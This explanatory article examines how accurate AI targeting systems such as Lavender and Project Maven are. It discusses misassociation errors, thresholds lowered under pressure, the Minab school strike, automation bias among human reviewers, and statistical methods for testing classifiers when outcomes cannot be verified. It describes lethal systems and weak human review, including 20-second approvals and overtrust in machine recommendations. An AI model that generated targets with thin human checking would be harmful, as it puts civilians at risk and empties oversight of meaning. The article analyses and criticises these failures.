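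B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones that militants had given to a son, a brother or "just a random man". The army would then bomb the new user at home with his family. Lewis and Ilachinski would call this kind of error misassociation.

A reviewer could easily miss this error in the file. The number belonged to a known member of Hamas, and the records show years of calls to other members, so the reviewer would mark the case as correct. The label is correct about the member, but he no longer has the phone. A reviewer who listened to recent calls might notice a different voice, but someone doing the 20-second check would notice the change only if the new user was a woman. Names can cause the same problem, and the sources said Lavender sometimes flagged people who had the same name and nickname as a militant.

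These mistakes probably became more common after the check, which took place in the second week of the war and could not measure the program's later accuracy. One officer said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war, as people lose them or lend them to relatives. Some of the features would also have become less informative. Moving house often may have been unusual in September 2023, but within weeks the war had driven hundreds of thousands of civilians from their homes.

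### What "affiliated" meant

+972 Magazine says the check measured how well Lavender identified a person's "affiliation with Hamas". Elsewhere the magazine treats the remaining 10 per cent as people who were not in the military wing. These standards differ because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers, clerks and rescue workers.

If the reviewers accepted any affiliation, the share of fighters could have been much lower than 90 per cent. Suppose that 30 of the 270 people they confirmed were police officers or civil defence workers who took no part in the fighting. Then only 240 of the 300 would be fighters, a precision of 80 per cent. At that rate, the whole list would contain 7,400 mistakes instead of 3,700.

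The sources could not say where affiliation with Hamas ended. One called it "a vague boundary" and asked whether it included a man who receives no salary from Hamas but helps the group "with all sorts of things", or a man who had left it. The training data suggest that at least some of Lavender's builders defined affiliation broadly. If the reviewers used the same definition, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a success, which is the problem of contaminated labels again, this time with labels applied to living people.

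### When the threshold moved

A precision figure applies only to the threshold used to measure it. B. said his unit was under constant pressure to produce targets, and on days when it ran out of people with high enough scores, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The definition of a Hamas operative then broadened, and the program started to flag police officers and civil defence staff.

The demand for more targets came from the top of the government. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November.

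If Lavender's scores tracked how likely someone was to be a fighter, the people it added at a lower threshold were less likely to be fighters than those already on the list. The table shows how this could change the list's accuracy. All the numbers in it are invented except the total of 37,000.

| Scores | Flagged | Fighters | Civilians | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, covered by the check | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90 per cent |
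| Lower, added afterwards | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 60 per cent |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 | 76 per cent |

Even the overall figure of 76 per cent would overstate the accuracy of the strikes on the days B. described, because the officers had already attacked the available people with high scores. Their new targets came from the second row, where four in ten were civilians. The officers could have repeated the check each time they moved the threshold. No source mentioned a second check, but there may have been one. It is also not known which threshold the reviewers used or how many people were above it at the time.

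### From flagged to struck

Ten per cent of the 37,000 people on the list is 3,700, with a range of about 2,400 to 5,000 from sampling error alone. Abraham told The New Yorker that his sources said the army knew the list contained thousands of civilians. He did not know how many of them were police officers, journalists or people who merely shared a militant's name.

Ben Daniel argues that "accuracy is not the same as restraint", and the size of the list supports him. If analysts had been wrong about 30 per cent of 50 senior commanders, they would have put 15 wrong people on the old list. A program that was wrong only 10 per cent of the time would still have put 3,700 wrong people on the new, much longer list.

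The 3,700 figure is an estimate of how many people were wrongly flagged, not how many were wrongly killed. Before attacking a junior militant, officers reportedly had to enter him into a tracking system, wait for an alert that he had gone home and check the expected harm to others. Many of those flagged were never attacked. One officer said that if a strike fell through, "you have another 36,000 waiting". By May 2025 the army's database of named militants listed about 8,900 as dead, far fewer than Lavender had flagged.

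The sources disagree about how long the army bombed junior militants at home. One said the army stopped after a week or two, mainly to save munitions, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came two weeks into the war. Abraham thought the practice was widespread for about two months. If the army's analysts examined every target independently, as its directives require, they would also have removed some of the 3,700 before anyone fired. Without a record of which flagged people the army attacked, nobody can convert the 10 per cent into a number of deaths.

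A strike on a flagged man did not always kill him either. One of Abraham's sources helped bomb a house with two families inside and learned afterwards that the target was not there. Abraham and Szor write that this happened in many cases. The check would count flagging such a man as a success if he belonged to Hamas, even though the strike killed only other people.

Most of the civilians killed in these attacks would have been bystanders. Two sources said that the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The army denies that its directives ever authorised strikes automatically on the basis of a fixed number. One officer gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. If the army bombed 100 such houses, killed everyone inside and had correctly identified 90 of its 100 targets, 90 of the 1,100 dead would be fighters, or about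 8 per cent. If it had correctly identified all 100, the share would be about 9 per cent.

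## Has AI reduced targeting errors in the field?

No public evidence shows that AI has reduced the number of people armed forces attack by mistake. AI could plausibly reduce it, because people made most of the errors that investigators have reconstructed, and software could have caught some of them. But the evidence from operations consists of a few individual strikes and one before-and-after comparison from Somalia. Nearly all of it concerns Project Maven, a program the US military has used mainly to find targets faster.

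### The argument that software could prevent errors

The laws of war require armed forces not to direct attacks at civilians and to take all feasible precautions to protect them. Lewis and Ilachinski argued in 2022 that debates about military AI had largely neglected the second duty, so they looked through CNA's collection of incidents for errors that software might have prevented.

They also proposed two tools besides the alerts for passers-by and switched vehicles. One would compare the image that planners used to estimate civilian harm with a newer one taken for the attack and point out differences, such as extra vehicles near a building. The other would look for protected symbols, such as a red cross or red crescent, that the crew had missed. Australia's armed forces have found this tool useful in field experiments. An armed group can misuse a red cross, so the alert would prompt the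 crew to look more closely but wouldn't settle whether the site is protected.

Lewis and Ilachinski also examined a drone strike in Kabul and concluded that several of their proposed tools might have helped avert it. This is weak evidence, because anyone who already knows what went wrong can choose a tool that would have addressed it. They called their work a first step and claimed no results from combat.

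An important advantage of these tools is that their false alarms do little harm. If a program mistakes a goat for a child, the crew loses a few seconds checking, but if a program that searches for enemy vehicles mistakes a farmer's pickup for one, the crew may attack it. The same computer vision can do either job, so its effect on civilians depends heavily on which job the military gives it. Lewis and Ilachinski were not optimistic about this, because they did not see armed forces anywhere seeking equipment in order to protect civilians.

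A broader version of the argument compares military AI with driverless cars. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) wrote that driverless cars have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, although a single crash can turn the public against them. He suggested that autonomous weapons might also prove safer overall, but warned that automation could produce deadly errors at scale. A weakness of the comparison is that people notice fatal car crashes whoever was driving, so researchers can count them, but nobody has a similar count of people misidentified in attacks with or without AI.

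### What Project Maven does

The Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The first software used computer vision to find and label vehicles and people in the images. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took over its work.

Palantir's version, the Maven Smart System, also combines drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted communications in a single display, proposes and ranks targets, and suggests which unit and weapon could attack each one. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the military added Anthropic's AI model Claude in late 2024, and that commanders could then request lists of particular kinds of target, such as radar stations or senior enemy commanders. The government has since barred Anthropic from military work because the company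 refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Other companies, including OpenAI, are taking its place.

Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the Maven program, said in an interview carried by techyes that many military operators wanted it to save American lives and reduce civilian harm. But she also found that the military intended it for selecting targets.

Finding a vehicle is a different task from judging who is inside it. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through of an AI-assisted attack, one program recognises trucks and crates in drone video and labels four figures "military-aged males" from their size and gait. Another uses phone records and social media to score a resident from 1 to 10 for how likely he is to belong to the enemy army. Even if the first program identified every truck, crate and man correctly, that would not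 be evidence that the men are soldiers.

The published accuracy figures for Maven measure only object recognition. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from 2024 showing that Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Livingstone also describes an experimental Air Force targeting program that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions in 2021, with a reported confidence of 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

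Software that is less accurate than people can still help them. Suppose the two Maven percentages mean that analysts can find 84 vehicles in 100 and Maven can find 60. If Maven found 60 per cent of the 16 that analysts missed, the two together would miss about 6. The gain would be smaller if both tended to miss the same vehicles, such as camouflaged ones. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because of camouflage.

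When software finds more vehicles, analysts have more to classify, so they can make more errors even if their false alarm rate stays the same. Suppose they wrongly classify one civilian vehicle in ten as hostile. If better detection shows them 200 civilian vehicles instead of 100, they will wrongly classify 20 instead of 10.

### A vehicle near Barisha

By the survivor's account, this happened during the October 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, recounts it from Manson's book and interviews by the American broadcaster NPR. Most of the surveillance aircraft and other sensors were trained on al-Baghdadi's compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old man named Barakat home through the village of Barisha. He said all three were farm labourers who had finished a day's work at an olive press.

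Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the car, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

The military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Manson revealed Maven's part in the attack only in 2026, more than six years later.

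Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. If the men were civilians, the error was in judging their car to be a threat, which resembles the mistake about the convoy in Uruzgan. Better detection may have made the outcome worse, because the helicopters might not have fired at a car that nobody had noticed. But if the car had been carrying Islamic State fighters, the same alert might have saved the soldiers on the raid, and one attack can't show which situation is more common.

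Few other strikes have any public link to Maven. In one case, described in Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an American official said the military had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". The outlet believed this was the first time the US military had publicly discussed AI's use in individual strikes. Months later, in late 2024, the military accepted that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. As at Barisha, the military's use of the software does not establish whether the software caused the error.

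### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle, an air base where American special forces were stationed. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's comparison of the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises that analysis and is the source of the table's figures. Deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows.

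| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in civilian deaths. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, roughly 35 more than before. The higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19 or so of the 54 additional deaths.

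The increase from one in seven of the earlier strikes (about 9) to one in five of the later ones (about 31) is weak evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous. With so few cases, a difference this large would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time if the risk per strike had not changed.

The rules for strikes also changed. In 2016 the Obama administration allowed air strikes to protect American and African troops fighting al-Shabab, but commanders had to identify the target and ensure that no bystanders would be hurt. In a March 2017 directive, Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" so that commanders could attack more freely, according to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role, Bot Mutiny reports. Any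 of these changes could have led to more strikes, more civilian deaths or both.

The timing of Trump's directive also complicates the comparison. It came about eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period combines some 16 months under the stricter rules with eight under the looser ones, while the "after" period falls entirely under the looser rules. The two periods could easily have differed even if Maven had no effect.

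A before-and-after comparison like this can neither isolate the software's effect nor rule out a benefit. If the looser rules alone would have doubled the deaths per strike, the actual rise of about a third could mean that Maven prevented some deaths. To separate the two effects, researchers would at least need to know which strikes used Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. Shabibi's article acknowledges that establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible", and fairly concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Intercept version's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is also accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that Maven caused the deaths.

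CNA's claim that its advice reduced civilian harm in Afghanistan by 20 per cent is based on a similar comparison. CNA had somewhat better evidence, because it had identified specific causes of harm before commanders changed their guidance and could sometimes measure harm per operation as well as in total. But other changes in the war could have contributed to this reduction too.

Civilian deaths are also a poor measure of Maven's accuracy. The woman and child near El Buur were killed in April 2018, a few months after Maven arrived, but the investigating officer mainly blamed haste. According to Shabibi, a US strike in September 2016, before Maven, killed up to 22 members of friendly forces. Attacking allies is a targeting error, but a count of civilian deaths would omit these deaths.

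Little is known about how well the software worked in Somalia. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Manson added that the operational risks of "messing up weren't as high", which suggests that the military tried the software where mistakes would put its operations at less risk.

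### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other counts are higher. Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

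The Americans had chosen a building, not a group of unknown people, so this was not a signature strike. The building should have been much easier to identify. It stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

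The US military had nevertheless kept its old label for the building. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. But the tool was not connected to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

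Turse (2026) reports in *Pentagon Report* that an early Pentagon finding attributed the attack to a "targeting error". The outdated record is the best-supported explanation of that error, but accounts of AI's part in it have changed. In March officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and blamed "human error in wartime". Former military officials told Albergotti much the same, saying that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets and that a fixed site like this one would have been on a list people had compiled over decades. Klare reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school's site was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but still describes AI's role as unclear.

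EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a more detailed account that Bloomberg published in October. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven recommended it for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he personally believed that a human had made the final decision.

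These accounts are compatible. People failed to correct the record, Maven could then have turned it into a recommendation, and other people could have approved that recommendation without checking. In that case, neither "human error" nor "AI error" describes the whole failure. The Pentagon's findings might show what happened, but it had not published them by late October. Lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to wait until after the November midterm elections to release them.

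Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Some targeting experts hope that software will check target lists against public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Such a check would probably have caught this error. But if Bloomberg's account is correct, the military was already using AI in the process, and it did not prevent the attack.

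The software's effect on errors depends on whether it checks the database. If it takes the "naval facility" entry as given, it will repeat the mistake, and may make it look more credible by placing the building on a ranked list. It can find the mistake by comparing the entry with recent images and public maps. This is another case of a wrong label, although this one was wrong because it had gone out of date. A second program could have checked the Minab label against public information, which is rarely possible when the question is whether an unknown man belongs to an armed group.

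The campaign's speed may have made checking harder. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. By 8 April the White House had counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. News reports differ on how many of the targets came from software. Livingstone wrote that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, while The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets within Maven.

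The targets may have been reviewed for longer than the pace of the attacks suggests. Albergotti's sources said that people would have looked over fixed targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and analysts had studied many of the sites for years. However, Bloomberg reported that Maven had reduced some of the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the optional check of the intelligence behind the school's entry.

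The Pentagon had also dismissed many of the people who might have objected. According to Politico, as cited by Livingstone, Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent in February and reduced Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one. Bloomberg reported that no specialist in civilian harm assessed the school before the strike. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. As in Somalia, the military changed its software and its safeguards at around the same time, so a rise in errors could come from either change.

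The Minab strike does not establish Maven's error rate. The White House claimed that all 13,000 targets were legitimate, but journalists documented damage to civilian buildings. If one target in 1,000 had been a civilian building with an outdated label, that would have been 13 mistakes. Some might never become public, particularly if the buildings were empty.

### Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

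The usual safeguard is a person who approves each target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress at a September 2026 hearing that such approval might not be enough to ensure control. They were concerned that a reviewer may not have time to authenticate what the software proposes. A related worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly.

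*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) reports two experiments on how people respond to such advice. Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed volunteers a series of aerial images marked as enemies or civilians, then showed one image again without its mark and asked which it was. A robot then gave random advice, and the volunteers could keep or change their answer. When the advice contradicted their answer, they changed it more often than not, which made them less accurate.

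In a larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. This suggests a short introduction to AI may not be enough training for a reviewer.

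Neither experiment reproduces the work of a targeting team. The volunteers were not professional analysts, and nobody died if they were wrong. In Holbrook's experiment they also had little more than a fading memory to go on, so they had some reason to give weight to a second opinion. An analyst who can replay the video or consult other intelligence might resist bad advice more often. On the other hand, the volunteers formed their own opinion before hearing the robot's, whereas someone reviewing a list of proposed targets sees the software's answer first.

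The relabelling study by Penquitt and colleagues is closer to that situation and suggests that people rely on a suggested label mainly when the image is ambiguous. Reviewers will therefore probably catch a program's error more often when it labels a bus as a tank than when it labels a civilian as a fighter.

A reviewer can also reject many targets without improving the list much. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who rejects 60 at random will remove about 6 wrong ones, and precision will stay at 90 per cent. A better reviewer who rejects 30 wrong targets and 30 correct ones will raise precision to just under 93 per cent, but 70 wrong targets will remain. The number of rejections is therefore poor evidence of careful review, and a requirement for human approval is even weaker evidence. The 20-second checks that an officer described for Lavender would have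 met that requirement, but the errors they caught would mainly have been women on the list.

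## How can a targeting classifier be tested when outcomes cannot be verified?

Scoring a classifier requires knowing who each person really was, and for most people a targeting program assesses, nobody finds out. Militaries rarely investigate people their analysts did not flag. They have more reason to investigate people they have attacked, but the attack destroys much of the evidence.

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which cases have known outcomes. Bail is the standard example. A court can learn whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not what a jailed defendant would have done. An engineer who tests a program only on released defendants therefore learns how it performs on people whom judges already thought fairly safe to release.

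Outcomes are especially hard to verify in the American campaign against alleged drug boats. By 30 November 2026 the military had killed at least 246 people in 73 disclosed strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, according to news agency counts in Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). A strike on 5 December raised the toll to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). After a November strike killed six people, US Southern Command, which runs the campaign, cited "confirmed intelligence" and called the dead "narco-terrorists". It released a partly blurred ten-second video of the explosion, but did not name the dead or say whether the boat had carried any drugs.

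Retired Coast Guard officers wrote in Just Security's *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful* that "destroyed vessels cannot be searched." Cargo occasionally survives, as when the Dominican navy recovered cocaine from one wreck in September 2025, but most of the boats sank with whatever they carried. If the military watched other boats and let them go, it may not know what those carried either.

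### How doctors test a test

Medicine has the same problem when the definitive test is invasive. For prostate cancer, the reference standard (the best available way to establish the truth) is a biopsy, and the classifier is a blood test. For years doctors mostly biopsied men whose blood test was abnormal, so they knew little about the cancers the blood test missed.

An invented example shows how much this can distort the results. A blood test flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Doctors biopsy all 200 and find 150 cancers, but they biopsy only 80 of the other 800 and find 4. Among the biopsied patients, the blood test missed 4 of 154 cancers, a miss rate of under 3 per cent, and its false alarm rate was 40 per cent (50 of 126 healthy patients). If the 80 are typical of the 800, however, that group has about 40 cancers. Across all 1,000 patients, the miss rate is then 21 per cent (40 of 190 cancers)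 and the false alarm rate is 6 per cent (50 of 810 healthy patients).

The statisticians Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction in 1983. It works only if the patients who had biopsies are typical of others with the same blood test result. If doctors chose the 80 because they had symptoms, the correction will overestimate the number of missed cancers. It is safer to offer the biopsy to people whatever their result. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, a large American study, did this and found cancer in about 15 per cent of 2,950 men whose blood tests had been normal throughout.

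The equivalent for targeting would be to investigate a random sample of people the program did not flag. Investigators would have a harder job than doctors, because no test settles whether a man is a fighter the way a biopsy usually settles whether he has cancer. A strike also leaves little evidence to re-examine, while a second pathologist can check the same biopsy slide years later.

### When 75 of 100 are unknown

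Suppose strikes have killed 100 people, all of whom the attackers had flagged. Investigators confirm that 15 were fighters and 10 were civilians, and cannot establish who the other 75 were. If all 75 were civilians, precision was 15 per cent. If all 75 were fighters, it was 90 per cent. In general,

confirmed fighters / all flagged ≤ precision ≤ (confirmed fighters + unknown) / all flagged

The gap between the two bounds always equals the share of unknown cases, here 75 percentage points. A larger campaign would not narrow it if the proportions stayed the same. With 1,000 deaths, the bounds would still be 15 and 90 per cent.

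Any single figure in that range depends on an assumption about the unknown dead. The figure would be 90 per cent under the default that officials described to the *New York Times* in 2012, and 15 per cent under the rule that ODNI stated in 2016. The table adds other possibilities, on the assumption that 8 of the 10 confirmed civilians were women or children and that all 75 unknown people were men.

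| What the tester assumes or does | Fighters among the 75 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes nothing | 0–75 | 15–90 per cent |
| Assumes the 75 are like all 25 confirmed dead | 45 | 60 per cent |
| Assumes the 75 are like the 17 confirmed men | 66 | 81 per cent |
| Assumes the 75 are no likelier to be fighters than the 25 confirmed dead | 0–45 | 15–60 per cent |
| Investigates a random 30 of the 75 and finds 18 fighters | About 35–55 | 50–70 per cent |

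The second and third rows both seem reasonable, but they differ by 21 points. The comparison with other men seems fairer because women and children are easy to recognise as civilians. But a military may find it easier to confirm dead fighters than dead civilian men, because it already has files on some fighters. In that case, 81 per cent would be too high.

Only the last row uses new evidence, and its range accounts only for sampling error. The range also assumes that investigators resolve all 30 cases, which they may not manage. If they identify 12 fighters and 8 civilians but can't resolve the other 10, precision could be anywhere from 40 to 73 per cent, even before allowing for sampling error. Investigating a few randomly chosen cases thoroughly is still more useful than looking quickly at all of them, because a quick look resolves only the easy ones.

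### When the reviewers are wrong too

The bounds assume that the 25 confirmed labels are correct. Reviewers make mistakes as well, but a tester who knows how often they do so can correct for it. The formula is the one that recovers a man's true probability of being a fighter from contaminated labels, applied here to a whole group:

true share of fighters = (confirmed share − *c*) / (1 − *u* − *c*)

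Here *u* is the share of fighters whom the reviewers fail to confirm, and *c* is the share of civilians whom they wrongly confirm. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the invented version of Lavender's check, reviewers confirmed 90 per cent of the sample, including every fighter and two-thirds of the civilians, so the corrected estimate is that 70 per cent of the sample were fighters. With the same 90 per cent confirmed, the estimate would be 80 per cent if reviewers had wrongly confirmed half of the civilians, and 50 per cent if they had wrongly confirmed four-fifths.

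The test therefore depends on measuring *c*. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing company Pinterest does this. The company uses a language model to label a daily sample of content and estimate how much of what users see breaks its rules. Its engineers measure the model's error rates on cases drawn at random from the same daily sample, because test cases chosen for convenience could give misleading rates.

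Pinterest can do this because experts can look at the picture again and apply a written policy. To measure *c* for a panel of targeting reviewers, a tester would need dozens of people who are definitely civilians but looked suspicious enough for a program to flag. Zaidan, the Al Jazeera bureau chief, might be one.

Some methods try to do without a reference standard. *Algebraic Ground Truth Inference* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) showed that a tester can calculate the error rates of three classifiers from how often they agree with one another, provided that their errors are independent. Three classifiers give seven unknowns (the base rate, and each classifier's accuracy on each of the two classes) and seven independent equations. Two classifiers give five unknowns but only three equations, so there is no unique solution. If the errors may be related, adding classifiers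 doesn't solve the problem, because each one adds more unknowns than equations.

Their experiments show how fragile the method is. On one standard data set, it estimated a classifier's accuracy at 88.7 per cent when the true figure was 88.4. On another, it estimated 94.8 per cent when the true figure was only 81.4, although the researchers had looked for data sets in which the errors would be close to independent. Intelligence sources are likely to be even less independent, as Zaidan's case suggests.

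### How many verified cases a test needs

Even with a perfect reference standard, a tester needs a great many cases to show that errors are rare. If a program's true false alarm rate is *f*, the chance that it raises no false alarm on *n* randomly chosen civilians is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To support the statement that *f* is below 0.01 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, *n* has to be large enough that a program with a rate of 0.01 per cent would pass the test by luck no more than 5 per cent of the time:

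(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 29,956

Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if no errors occur in *n* cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. If a classifier is tested on about 30,000 verified civilians without a false alarm, its true false alarm rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. If it makes mistakes during the test, the test must include more people to support the same conclusion.

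| False alarms during the test | Verified civilians needed to support a rate below 0.01 per cent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

Requiring a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent is strict but not excessive, because a classifier that met it would still wrongly flag about 230 civilians in a territory with Gaza's population.

The test requires few investigations where fighters are rare, because nearly everyone in a random sample of the population will be a civilian and false alarms can occur only among the people the program flags. The testers can run the program on 30,000 people and investigate only the ones it flags. If they can't establish who one of the flagged people was, they have to allow for one false alarm, and the sample they need rises to 47,000 people.

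The 30,000 people also have to resemble those the program will search. A program could clear 30,000 schoolchildren and still flag every long-distance lorry driver. It is also likely to make the same mistakes about people who share a village or an employer, so 30,000 people from a few towns provide less information than 30,000 from the whole country.

Measuring the miss rate takes fewer cases, but they must be verified fighters, who are much harder to find. If a program finds 29 out of 29 verified fighters, its miss rate is probably below 10 per cent. Even if SKYNET had found all seven couriers in its test, its true miss rate could have been as high as 35 per cent. To measure precision, the tester has to verify people the program has flagged. If 29 out of 29 turn out to be fighters, precision is probably above 90 per cent, and it takes 299 out of 299 to support a figure above 99 per cent.

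### Boats the Coast Guard boarded

The US Coast Guard stops and searches suspected drug boats, which produces verified outcomes that air strikes do not. It reported its results for boats heading towards the United States between September 2024 and early October 2025 in a letter to Senator Rand Paul, quoted by Malashenko (2025) in *Fact Check*.

| Where the Coast Guard stopped the boats | Boats | No contraband on board | No apparent federal crime |
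|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 212 | 41 (19 per cent) | 24 (11 per cent) |
| Caribbean | 69 | 14 (20 per cent) | 11 (16 per cent) |
| Off Venezuela | 14 | 3 (21 per cent) | 2 (14 per cent) |

About a fifth of the boats had no contraband. The Venezuelan figure is the most relevant to the early strikes, but it covers only 14 boats, so the true share could be from about 5 to 51 per cent. Malashenko was correcting a social media post that had reversed the numbers and said that 79 per cent of the boats carried nothing.

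Other Coast Guard data give higher shares. PolitiFact (2025) reported that the service disrupted drug runs in 91 of 125 interceptions in the year to September 2024, but not in the other 27 per cent. In 2021 the share without a disruption was 41 per cent. The Coast Guard did not explain what it counts as a disruption. Fox News reported that an inspector general found no seizure results in 58 per cent of the service's counter-drug case files from 2021 to 2023.

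If the 19 per cent applied to the military's targets, about 14 of the 73 disclosed strikes would have hit boats without drugs. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher, told PolitiFact that the figure might not apply because the people who decide to fire may demand much greater certainty than those who decide to board. The administration insists that it uses intelligence to select the boats carefully.

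But many of the boats the Coast Guard stopped had also been picked out as suspicious. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026), a report by the congressional watchdog, explains that a task force under Southern Command finds suspected smugglers using aircraft, ships and intelligence, then passes them to the Coast Guard. Southern Command, which now carries out the strikes, therefore helped choose many of the boats that turned out to be empty. It may fire only at the boats it is surest about, but it has released nothing that would let an outsider check.

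Crews throw drugs overboard when they see a patrol, so some of the 41 empty boats may have been carrying drugs. The 24 with no apparent crime are better candidates for false alarms. The boardings also don't cover boats that nobody suspected. GAO describes a measure that compares the cocaine the Coast Guard removes with the total "known flow", which comes from a database of known and suspected shipments. A shipment that every agency missed is absent from both numbers, so the measure can't give a true miss rate.

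### What happened to the survivors

A US strike in October 2025 killed two men on a semi-submersible vessel in the Caribbean, and two others survived. The United States sent one survivor home to Colombia and the other to Ecuador, The Intercept (2026) reported. Ecuador released its citizen because prosecutors had no evidence that he had committed a crime in Ecuador, according to Newser's *Seeing No Crime, Ecuador Frees Survivor of US Strike* (2025). His release does not make him a false alarm, since semi-submersibles are rarely used for fishing and the strike had destroyed whatever this one was carrying.

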